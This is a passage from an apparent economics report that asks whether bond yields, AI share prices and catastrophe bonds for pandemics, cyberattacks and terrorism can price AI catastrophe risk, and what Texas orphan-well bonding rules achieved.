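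A June 2026 version, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, keeps the main theory. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, the paper finds that medium-term real rates across countries rise with expected and actual growth. It also acknowledges that yields could stay flat or fall if greater uncertainty led people to save more as a precaution, if consumers were short-sighted, or if AI created so many new things to buy that an extra dollar remained valuable even to the rich.

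When Halperin was interviewed in March for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. Halperin concluded that investors did not expect growth of 30% a year within the next five or ten years, and perhaps not within twenty. The rise since the pandemic probably had more to do with central banks fighting inflation, though borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it. Halperin conceded that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

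The same goes for a considerable risk of extinction. Between the end of 2022 and March 2026, the 30-year real rate rose by 1.15 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, investors coming to believe in a 29% chance of extinction within 30 years would have been enough to cause that rise. An ordinary movement in interest rates could therefore conceal a great deal of fear, although such fear is not a plausible explanation for this one.

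Companies' spending suggests more dramatic change than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the largest US technology companies are investing so much in AI that their spending, combined with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high but very uncertain economic growth. The people who approve data centres may simply be more optimistic than those who buy government bonds.

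### Yields around 30 AI releases

The level of interest rates has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of AI. Andrews and Farboodi instead examined how yields changed around major model releases. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. These four developers most consistently had models near the top of the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences.

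Andrews and Farboodi focused on bonds because a share price can rise either when investors expect larger profits or when they place a higher value on future money. A Treasury bond's payments are fixed, so its price mostly reflects how much investors value future money.

Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were clearest at longer maturities and generally began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early access to the models might explain the early start. METR, for instance, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for testing a week before its public release.

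Because there were only thirty events and yields move every day for other reasons, Andrews and Farboodi estimated how often chance alone would produce such large falls. For a permutation test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. For a time-shift test, they kept the real dates but moved the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The time-shift test allows for the possibility that one developer's release prompts another's. However, it needs yields from so long after each release that they had to leave out every release after 7 July 2025.

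They also used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to separate good news about the speed of AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table shows the probability of a result at least as extreme if the releases had no effect, corrected for the number of different bonds tested.

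| Releases | Test | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Time-shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved closer | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved closer | Time-shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved away | Permutation | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Forecast moved away | Time-shift | 100% | 100% |

By the usual 5% standard, the evidence is reasonably strong for releases that brought good news about AI progress. For all releases combined, it is convincing only in the shorter window with the permutation test. Yields also tended to fall more when the Metaculus forecast shifted earlier by a larger amount. For ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS), the rank correlation between the two was 0.61 in the shorter window. In the longer window it was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

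A few unusual weeks could have produced the result. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, both on 14 March 2023. Removing any single date made little difference. Without some combinations of two or three dates, yields still fell, but the fall was no longer statistically significant. Developers might also schedule releases around events that move the bond market anyway. Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic reports and Treasury auctions, and the falls in long-term yields around good news still stood out.

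Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found movements in the same direction with a different method. They studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of the US rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day windows around AI releases, however, their four estimates each fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points, so AI news does not seem to explain the rise. They based their release dates on the earlier studies, so their result is more a check on how interest rates were measured than on which events were chosen.

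### How far beliefs would have to move

Yields fell, but the theory predicts that they would rise if each release made investors expect a transformation sooner. Andrews and Farboodi used a simplified model, close to the Ramsey rule, to work out what investors would have to believe for yields to fall. They estimated that the average release lowered real interest rates more than ten years ahead by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates.

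In the formula, a 0.098-point fall in x could explain this, meaning that investors saw a smaller yearly chance of an extreme outcome. With σ at 2, a fall half as large in g, expected yearly growth, could also explain it (0.049 points), as could a mixture of the two. Uncertainty about growth seemed to play little part, because it would have affected distant rates differently from nearer ones.

The extreme outcome could also be a good one. If AI made everyone so rich that money no longer mattered, a bond's payment would be worth nothing, just as it would be if everyone were dead. A lower x could therefore mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction or less hopeful of unlimited abundance, and the model does not separate the two explanations.

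Changes in x alone cannot explain the results. By the ratio argument for bonds that pay on the same date, a change in the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance should not change the price of ordinary Treasury bonds relative to TIPS. But around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

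The estimates are hard to believe when added together. Over 30 releases, they imply that expected annual growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points. For the second to hold, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or raised their estimate between releases. The whole 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations.

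### Other reasons for yields to fall

In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may miss those gains and may see their wages lose value, so they save more.

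In 2023, Chow and colleagues thought inequality would not matter much. They argued that prices roughly reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so if a small elite became very rich, its reluctance to save would still push rates up. The disagreement is over who sets the price of Treasury bonds. Rates should rise if the winners from AI set it, but could fall if people who fear losing their jobs do. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), makes different assumptions and predicts that rates would rise well before any breakthrough, as households competed to build up wealth.

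Andrews and Farboodi discuss two further explanations. In a model by Ricardo Caballero, an AI boom mainly benefits wealthy households, who save a larger share of their money than others do. They put some of the extra savings into safe bonds. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one does not require anyone to expect to become poorer.

The other explanation, from Howard Kung and colleagues, is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring that debt against default should have fallen around the releases. Five-year Treasury yields fell, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year default insurance. This counts against the explanation, but the insurance covers only the next five years, and investors may be thinking about the government's finances over several decades.

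All three explanations account for the falling yields without any change in how dangerous investors think AI is. None readily explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases when Metaculus forecasters became less optimistic about progress. Those releases may not have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17 releases.

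AI also pushes interest rates up because companies borrow heavily to build data centres. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that weaker housing investment is offsetting this effect for now. Part of any change in yields may therefore depend on how much companies need to borrow to build AI, and have little to do with how AI will affect the world in thirty years.

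### Open and closed models

The choice of releases matters a great deal. Almost all the models in the original version of Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, meaning that their developers kept the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, private. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed.

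Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points within 15 trading days of a closed release and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after an open one. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect across all releases combined was close to zero. In some tests, the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

Björkegren found no consistent difference between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open models. Either trait might have been the cause instead of openness itself, since open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones and many come from China. It also made no consistent difference whether the Metaculus forecast had moved closer or further away, the distinction that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. The two studies use different sets of releases, and with so few events it is hard to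 say which pattern will last.

Fear of catastrophe could explain why yields rose after open releases, since users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. Under the Ramsey rule, a greater chance of extinction raises yields. But faster growth also raises them, and open models might speed growth by spreading AI's benefits more widely. Björkegren also suggests a simpler explanation, that open models let many more companies invest in AI and those companies have to borrow.

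### AI shares as insurance against AI

Chow and colleagues argue that the share prices of AI companies are even harder to interpret than Treasury yields. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth could raise profits enormously. But rapid growth would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today, so even good news about AI could lower share prices.

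Large movements can also have nothing to do with safety. In January 2025 the AI chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in stock market value in one day. Björkegren notes that people attributed the sell-off to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of R1, an open model, a week earlier. Andrews and Farboodi found little pattern in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 across the 30 releases they studied.

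High AI share prices could even be a sign of fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes investors who buy AI shares as protection in case AI takes away their livelihoods. In the paper's model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. The household then consumes 25% less than before, but its AI shares do well just when it needs the money.

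With the model's figures, dividends on AI shares would multiply by 3.2 after such a leap, and those on other shares by only 1.2. The leap would also leave the household poorer, so each extra dollar would be worth about 3.2 times as much to it. If the chance of a leap is 1% a year, AI shares in the model are worth roughly twice as much as other shares per dollar of current dividends.

The protection is incomplete because the household cannot buy the most valuable claims on AI, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. If it could, the premium would largely disappear. By this reasoning, a stock market listing like the one Anthropic is preparing should reduce the premium a little by giving the public another way to buy a share of AI's profits.

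Extinction risk shrinks the premium on AI shares because dividends are no use to a household that does not survive. The possibility of a leap next year adds about 10 cents to the value of AI shares and 4 cents to the value of other shares for each dollar of current dividends, before ordinary discounting. If half of all leaps killed everyone, those amounts would fall to 5 cents and 2 cents, and the advantage of AI shares would drop from about 6 cents to 3.

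AI shares could therefore become cheaper relative to other shares because investors were more afraid of extinction or because they were less afraid of losing their jobs. A regulator could not tell from the relative price which fear had changed.

AI agents wrote nearly all of this paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page-and-a-half outline and a set of 25 tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen's preface lists some errors that remain. The agents failed to cite several relevant papers, including Andrews and Farboodi's. Proposition 3, which concerns investors who might block beneficial AI because they cannot insure against its harms, is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction.

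Another error Chen lists is that the paper sets consumption after extinction to zero, when it would be cleaner to leave it undefined. Taken literally, this would make an extra dollar infinitely valuable in the model, though nobody would be alive to spend it. The paper avoids this problem when calculating the premium by giving no value to payments after extinction, so the result that extinction risk shrinks the premium still follows. But the paper uses the high prices of technology shares only to illustrate its theory, and larger expected profits could also explain those prices.

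### Whose risk the prices measure

These studies offer fair evidence that bond investors react to AI progress, at least when a leading developer releases a closed model, but the reaction does not measure danger. To price an AI catastrophe bond, a buyer would need to estimate the chance of a defined disaster, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid, within the next three years. A 30-year Treasury yield combines beliefs about growth, inflation, government debt, extinction and the demand for savings over a much longer period.

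Nobody could use the yields to tell which developer is reckless, either. Each developer in Andrews and Farboodi's sample has only six to ten releases, and many came very close together. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released major models within a week, so most of the yield changes around one release also fell around the other two.

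## How catastrophe bonds have coped with pandemics, cyberattacks and terrorism

Investors have already bought catastrophe bonds against several dangers with little history, including pandemics, cyberattacks and terrorism. The prices of these bonds are better evidence of what investors would charge for AI risk than Treasury yields are.

### The going rate in 2026

Hurricanes and earthquakes dominate the catastrophe bond market and largely determine its prices. The market as a whole yielded 9.42% a year at the end of May 2026, including interest on the collateral but before any losses, according to *Cat bond market yield rises to 9.42% in May* by Artemis, a news service that covers these bonds. The yield had fallen by about 14% in a year, from roughly 11%. Artemis' *Cat bonds not as soft as a quarter ago* reports a forecast by the consultancy Lane Financial that investors would earn 6% in 2026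 after expected losses.

Much of the fall in spreads came from a greater supply of investors' money. In February, Artemis reported that strong investor demand was pushing prices down, and that by some estimates new bonds paid around 30% less than a couple of years earlier. The frequency of hurricanes had not fallen by 30% over that period. Spreads also widen in spring as the Atlantic hurricane season approaches. Money was still plentiful in late November, when the insurer Allied World enlarged a bond to $375 million at reduced pricing (Willard, 2026, *Allied World secures upsized $375m 2001 CAT Re 2026-1 cat bond*). A falling spread on an AI bond could therefore mean that the developer had become safer, or only that pension funds had more cash to invest.

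S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* put cyber bonds' share of the catastrophe bond market at 1.3% in July 2026. About $855 million of them appear to have been outstanding at the time, which implies a total market of roughly $65 billion.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to get emergency money to poor countries early in an epidemic. In West Africa's Ebola epidemic three years earlier, much of the aid had arrived after the disease was out of control. The bonds came in two classes, and investors wanted far more than the bank offered.

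| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | $225 million | $95 million |
| Yearly payment above the interbank interest rate | 6.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Diseases covered | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, Lassa fever and two others |
| Deaths needed for a coronavirus payout | 2,500 | 250 |
| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | One sixth of principal | All of it |

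A further $105 million of cover came from swaps, contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond.

The pandemic bonds paid out only if at least 20 people had died in a second country, at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, and cases in poorer countries were still growing. Together, these conditions kept investors from paying for a local outbreak that was already fading. But an epidemic is cheapest to stop in its first weeks, when the bonds could not pay out.

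The first real test of pandemic bonds was an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people. The bonds paid out nothing because very few of those deaths were outside the country. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the scheme had failed and should end early, and that the money going to investors should be given to poor countries instead.

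In mid-April 2020, the modelling firm AIR Worldwide confirmed that the COVID-19 outbreak had met every condition for a payout. By then the virus had killed well over 100,000 people. Class B investors lost their whole $95 million and Class A investors lost $37.5 million. Including the swaps, the payout totalled about $196 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 countries, or about $3 million each. The bank later dropped its plans for a second issue.

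Critics also complained that the bonds enriched investors, but over three years investors lost $132.5 million and received about $75 million in payments above the interbank rate. Class A investors fared much better than those in the other class. They earned about 19.5% of their principal in extra interest and lost 16.7%, so they came out slightly ahead even after the worst pandemic in a century.

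The cap on coronavirus losses protected investors, who could have lost everything in an influenza pandemic. In 2017 it was sensible to treat influenza as the greater danger, since it had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, while the two recent coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, had killed fewer than 2,000 between them. But the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, which the contract treated as the minor risk. Anyone listing the failures that would trigger an AI bond would also have to judge which dangers matter most, with less history to go on.

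### How a cyber bond pays

Beazley, a specialist insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond, a small private deal, in January 2023. It returned that December with a $140 million bond under Rule 144A and followed it with bonds of $160 million and $210 million in 2024, according to Artemis.

*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) lists ten cyber deals by five sponsors between January 2023 and September 2024. Some were reinsurance contracts rather than bonds. Seven had indemnity triggers, and Swiss Re's two had industry-loss triggers. The remaining deal, from the reinsurer Hannover Re, had a parametric trigger based on how long certain regions of a large American cloud provider stayed offline.

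Pain put the total value of cyber catastrophe bonds at around $800 million, or about 0.2% of the estimated $400 billion to $450 billion that cyber insurers could owe if every policy paid in full. Most of the risk that insurers pass on goes to reinsurers.

Investors in a cyber bond start to lose money when the sponsor's losses reach the attachment point. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* describes Beazley's largest bond so far, sold in December 2025 in three layers. Class C covers a share of Beazley's losses between $500 million and $600 million from a single event, Class B a share between $600 million and $1 billion, and Class A a share between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. If one attack cost Beazley $800 million, Class C investors would lose all of their $60 million, Class B investors would lose half of their $100 million, and Class A investors would lose nothing.

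### What investors charge for cyber risk

The table shows Beazley's bonds since December 2023. The risk multiple here is the whole spread divided by the expected loss.

| Bond | Expected loss | Spread | Risk multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| May 2024 | 1.26% | 13.25% | 10.5 |
| September 2024 | 0.93% | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| December 2025, Class C | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
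| December 2025, Class B | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| December 2025, Class A | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

These multiples are far above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property catastrophe bonds, as reported in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. The article summarises a study by the rating agency AM Best, which said the lower multiples of December 2025 might mean that investors were charging less for unfamiliarity. AM Best also suggested that Beazley and Chubb, another insurer that sells cyber bonds, had helped by explaining their portfolios and models to buyers. This would fit the AI risk bond model, in which better information lowers the yield even if the danger stays the same.

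The Class B layer's spread is 31% lower than that of the December 2023 bond, though its expected loss is almost the same. This may not mean that investors have grown more comfortable with cyber risk in particular, because new catastrophe bonds of all kinds became around 30% cheaper for issuers over roughly the same period.

Reti and Weil's guess at the price of an AI bond is fairly consistent with this comparison. They assumed an expected loss of 2% and a coupon of 10% to 14%, and Beazley's Class C layer has an expected loss of 2.05% and pays 10.5%. But the early cyber bonds are probably a better guide to a new product, and at their multiple of about 10, a bond with a 2% expected loss would pay more than 20% a year. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because multiples tend to be larger for less likely losses and the early cyber bonds had expected losses nearer 1%.

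A $100 million AI bond would then cost the developer over $20 million a year instead of $10 million. Such a high multiple may partly reflect investors' distrust of the modelled expected loss. If buyers of the December 2023 bond had wanted only the property market's multiple of 2.97, a 13% spread would mean they estimated the expected loss at 4.4%, three and a half times the official figure.

### Where the expected loss comes from

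An expected loss of 1.26% is a modelled estimate. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, describes how modellers produce such figures. Past claims are of limited use because attackers and software keep changing, so modellers write scenarios, such as a long cloud outage or malicious code hidden in a popular program, and estimate which companies each would hit. They then simulate large numbers of these events to get a range of losses for an insurer's whole portfolio.

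Modellers can also start with a real incident and consider what would have happened if it had lasted longer or reached more systems. Modellers of AI risk could do the same with near misses. But Currat and colleagues stress that judging whether a scenario is plausible takes expert opinion. Three firms supply most of the models, and their results can differ for the same set of policies.

There has also been little experience with which to correct the models. The model for the December 2023 bond put the yearly chance of any loss to investors at 1.71%, or about once in 58 years. A few years without a loss would be likely whether the true chance was 1% or 4%. Currat and colleagues call the capital markets "largely untested" for cyber events that hit the whole economy.

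Cyber bonds show that investors will accept a model built from scenarios in place of a long record, if the modeller has a detailed list of what the insurer covers and the spread leaves a wide margin for error. Beazley can supply such a list, with the industry, size and technology of its policyholders. An AI developer could say who its customers are, but a catastrophe could also harm anyone else.

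### Claude Mythos and the bonds already sold

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public as too dangerous. According to Currat and colleagues, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. It turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

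This news concerned the exact risk that cyber bond holders had insured. Currat and colleagues warn that an attacker with a similar model could exploit a flaw in widely used software and cause losses at thousands of insured companies at once. They add that defenders can use the same tools, and that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after early access to Mythos. It was therefore unclear whether the bonds' prices should rise or fall.

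The market produced very few prices. By mid-July, S&P Global Ratings had counted one new cyber deal in 2026, a $35 million Hannover Re bond covering cloud outages. No cyber bond under Rule 144A had followed by early September. S&P attributes the slow year mainly to sponsors. Reinsurance was cheap and plentiful, so insurers had little reason to pay investors for cover. AXIS and Swiss Re, which had both sold cyber bonds in 2023, had already let theirs lapse. The shortage of deals is therefore weak evidence that investors feared Mythos.

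S&P reports that premiums for ordinary cyber insurance had fallen for several quarters in a row, even though attacks were becoming cheaper to carry out, faster and more common, partly because of AI. Competition between insurers pushed premiums down despite the growing threat. Better defences had limited the losses from individual attacks, which justifies some of the fall, but S&P thought that continued price cuts could lead to losses for insurers. If AI developers bought cover in a market like that, their premiums could fall while their systems became more dangerous.

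The public evidence also doesn't settle whether the existing bonds lost value after April. Pain notes that cyber bonds are seldom traded, and a thinly traded bond can keep its quoted price for some time after its holders have changed their minds about its value.

Man Group argues that the bonds would withstand Mythos because they have high attachment points and most cover each event separately, Willard reports. If AI tools led to a thousand medium-sized attacks, Beazley might pay many claims without any single event costing it $500 million. Man Group has a commercial interest in catastrophe bonds, having opened a fund that invests in them in October 2025, according to Artemis' *Man AHL launches awaited UCITS strategy, the Man Systematic Cat Bonds fund* (2025).

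The argument is sound but limited. A Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 illustrates it on a small scale. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports an estimate from the fund manager Euler ILS that the outage would cost cyber insurers between $100 million and $1 billion in total. Even at the top of that range, Beazley would have had to bear half of the industry's losses before investors in its catastrophe bonds lost any money.

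But the design gives much less protection against the scenario that worries Currat and colleagues, in which one flaw hits thousands of companies at once. The outcome could then depend largely on whether the contract counted the attacks as a single event. Pain found that definitions of an event, including its time limits, varied between deals. Chubb's $150 million bond, East Lane Re VII (Series 2026-1), lacks the design's protection altogether because it adds up losses from many events. It is the first cyber bond under Rule 144A to do so, and its investors could lose money from a steady run of AI-assisted attacks. AM Best noted that its multiple was 5.4, lower than the 6.7 on Chubb's earlier bond, although one might expect broader cover to cost more.

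Man Group's reassurance is somewhat awkward for the idea of AI catastrophe bonds. Bonds that are barely affected by a large jump in AI's abilities are a good investment, but they give little warning of danger. If an AI bond were equally unlikely to be triggered, its price might hardly move when a developer released something alarming.

*Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reports that on 23 November Beazley was seeking at least $200 million. The final spread should be the first price for a bond of this kind since Mythos, and it can be compared with the spread on the December 2025 bond. If investors again accept about 9% for an expected loss of about 1.3%, they will have treated cyber risk as no worse than before, or perhaps as slightly worse, because spreads on other catastrophe bonds have fallen in the meantime. The modelled expected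 loss matters as much as the spread. If modellers have raised it for the same layer of losses, Mythos has changed the price through the model, whatever happens to the multiple of spread to expected loss.

### Terrorism

Terrorists choose their targets and adapt when someone protects one, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next. Investors still charge far less for terrorism than for cyberattacks. Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro from fourth Baltic PCC catastrophe* reports that Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, sold a £100 million bond in 2026 with a spread of 5.5%, or 2.18 times the expected loss. The expected loss must therefore be about 2.5%. Pool Re's three earlier bonds, from 2019, 2022 and 2025, had multiples between 2.18 and 2.32. The first was as cheap as the latest, so investors did not charge extra for its novelty.

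Part of the explanation is that modellers generally separate the damage a terrorist attack would do from the chance that anyone attempts it. Estimating the damage from a truck bomb outside a particular building is an engineering problem, much like estimating the damage from a hurricane. Modellers rely on security specialists and the record of past plots to judge how often attacks will be attempted. A bomb also destroys buildings only within a limited area, so an insurer can avoid covering too many on one street. Damage from a flaw in widely used software is not confined to one area, and neither is damage from a dangerous AI model that anyone can copy.

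Governments also made terrorism risk easier to sell. The British state backs Pool Re, which was set up in 1993 after IRA bombs in London had driven insurers out of the market. In the United States, a federal programme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and reimburses them for part of their losses above a deductible. Currat and colleagues describe similar schemes in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. Investors in these countries can take on a defined part of the risk without having to work out who would pay for the worst possible attack.

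The first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States came only in 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks of September 2001. Evans (2026) reports that it gave the insurer AXA XL $67.5 million of retrocession, which is reinsurance bought by reinsurers. That is a small sum for a country the size of the United States.

Bonds had covered terrorism indirectly before. AXA IM Alts' *More diverse ILS landscape not necessarily more diversified portfolios* mentions bonds from 2003 that would have paid out if the 2006 football World Cup had been cancelled, with terrorism as the main danger. Cancellation is easy to verify, so nobody would have had to estimate the damage from an attack. An AI bond could have a similarly simple trigger, for example a payments network staying closed for more than a week. But someone would still have to establish that an AI system caused the closure, or else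 the developer would also be charged for every other possible cause.

### Storms over data centres

Discussions of catastrophe bonds for AI are often about insuring data centres against fire, flood or power loss, rather than covering catastrophes caused by AI. The companies building data centres want this insurance. Willard (2026), in *Standardised parametric triggers & portfolio aggregation to drive ILS into digital infrastructure*, reports the consultancy Oliver Wyman's view that standard measurable triggers and the pooling of many sites would bring investors into this field.

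Those are reasonable suggestions for a fairly familiar risk. If a bond covered data centres in Texas against tornadoes, its spread would depend on the weather, the buildings and the value of the chips inside. The spread would be the same whether the developer using the building was careful or reckless. A boom in these bonds would not put a price on the harm that AI does to other people.

Hannover Re's cloud outage bond falls between the two. It pays when a cloud region stays offline for long enough, whatever the cause, so an AI-assisted attack could trigger it. Investors have bought it three times, in growing amounts, from $13.75 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2026. The trigger is easy to check, and investors learn quickly whether they have lost money. That matters because, as S&P explains, claims after a cyberattack can take a long time to develop, and investors' collateral may stay locked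 up until they do.

### Why these bonds found buyers

Sponsors of pandemic, cyber and terrorism bonds limited the risk they covered until investors felt able to price it, though the dangers themselves remained unpredictable. The World Bank capped coronavirus losses for most of its investors. Beazley's bonds cover only layers of loss above $500 million. Beazley and its other reinsurers remain exposed to smaller losses, so Beazley has a reason to choose its policyholders carefully. Cyber insurers also commonly exclude war and often attacks by states, so a bond based on an insurer's own losses may leave out some of the worst cases. The same limits would make an AI bond easier to sell but would remove much of the cover the public most needs.

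Diversification was the other attraction, and in this respect AI looks closer to cyber than to terrorism. Pain found that investors worried about a cyberattack that hit many companies at once and dragged down the price of other assets. They still bought cyber bonds, but in small amounts and at high multiples. One person Pain interviewed thought that funds might eventually put 5% to 10% of their money, or $5 billion to $10 billion, into cyber, but that $2 billion to $3 billion of new bonds was a more realistic aim within three years. Two years later, the amount of cyber bonds outstanding is still below $1 billion. Given that record, the $3 billion to $5 billion that Reti and Weil imagine for AI within years looks optimistic unless a law creates the demand.

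The evidence so far concerns whether investors will price these risks. The bonds offer far less evidence that a price makes anyone more careful, because none of the sponsors created the danger. Donors and the World Bank paid the coupons on the pandemic bonds, and no government paid more for neglecting its hospitals.

Cyber insurance does influence some of the people who can reduce the risk, because a company has to meet its insurer's security requirements to get cover. S&P credits those requirements with helping to keep losses down. But insurers seem to exert this influence mostly by threatening to refuse cover. Currat and colleagues heard in interviews that insurers demand a minimum standard of security and that, beyond a certain point, better security doesn't lower a company's premium any further. Insurers like these would push a developer to meet the minimum standard but give it little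 reason to exceed it.

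## What happened when oil producers and banks faced similar pressure

Oil producers, unlike the sponsors of pandemic and cyber bonds, create the danger they have to insure against. An old well can pollute groundwater unless someone plugs it. If the producer goes bankrupt before doing so, it leaves an orphan well that the state may have to plug. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond against such costs. The law's results are some of the best evidence on whether compulsory financial cover makes dangerous companies safer.

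### Licences and departures

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the rule's effects. The rule came into force in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose their own deadlines. For a year, some producers therefore had bonds while similar ones did not, and Boomhower could compare their output in the same month.

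Many small producers gave up their licences. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, shows the share of established producers that left in each March-to-February year.

| Producers, by output | Year before the rule | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
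| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

In the main estimates, the rule raised producers' exit rate by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points. About 6,100 producers a year came up for renewal in that comparison, so roughly 325 to 400 left because of the rule. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such rule change, gave an estimate of 7.5 points.

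Among the smallest 80% of producers, output fell by about 5% once a company had to hold a bond. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect. Small producers also handed over many of their leases, the plots where they had the right to drill. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and some high-cost production stopped altogether.

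### Cleaner wells

Departing companies left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from one orphan well at $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, so the improvement would be worth about $19 million a year. Violations of water protection rules fell by a quarter across all leases and by a third on the leases of the smallest 80% of producers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

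The result for orphan wells is the most convincing, because the bonds dealt directly with that problem and the comparison with Louisiana barely changed the estimate. The same comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%. Half of the blowout records also lacked the permit number needed to link them reliably to a company, so Boomhower could not show that small producers accounted for the fall.

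Some of the gains came from companies leaving the industry. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the producers with the worst environmental records tended to leave, while others improved their practices or produced less. Texans benefited either way, but advocates of AI catastrophe bonds mostly expect a developer to stay in business and become safer, and the Texas figures are weaker evidence for that.

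### Money the producer has to repay

Most of these bonds were surety bonds, which work differently from catastrophe bonds. The producer pays a premium to a surety, usually an insurance company, which promises to pay the state if the producer fails to plug its wells. If the surety has to pay, it can demand the money back from the producer. In *Lawyers Surety Corp. v. State*, a Texas dispute from the 1980s, the regulator sued two operators and their surety for the full value of the bonds, and the surety sought repayment from both operators.

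If a producer with a $50,000 surety bond abandons a well, the surety pays the state $50,000 and then claims that amount from the producer. With a catastrophe bond of the same size, investors would lose the $50,000 and the producer would owe them nothing. The surety bond protects the public if the producer goes bankrupt, but a solvent producer still bears the cost, so it creates much less moral hazard than a catastrophe bond.

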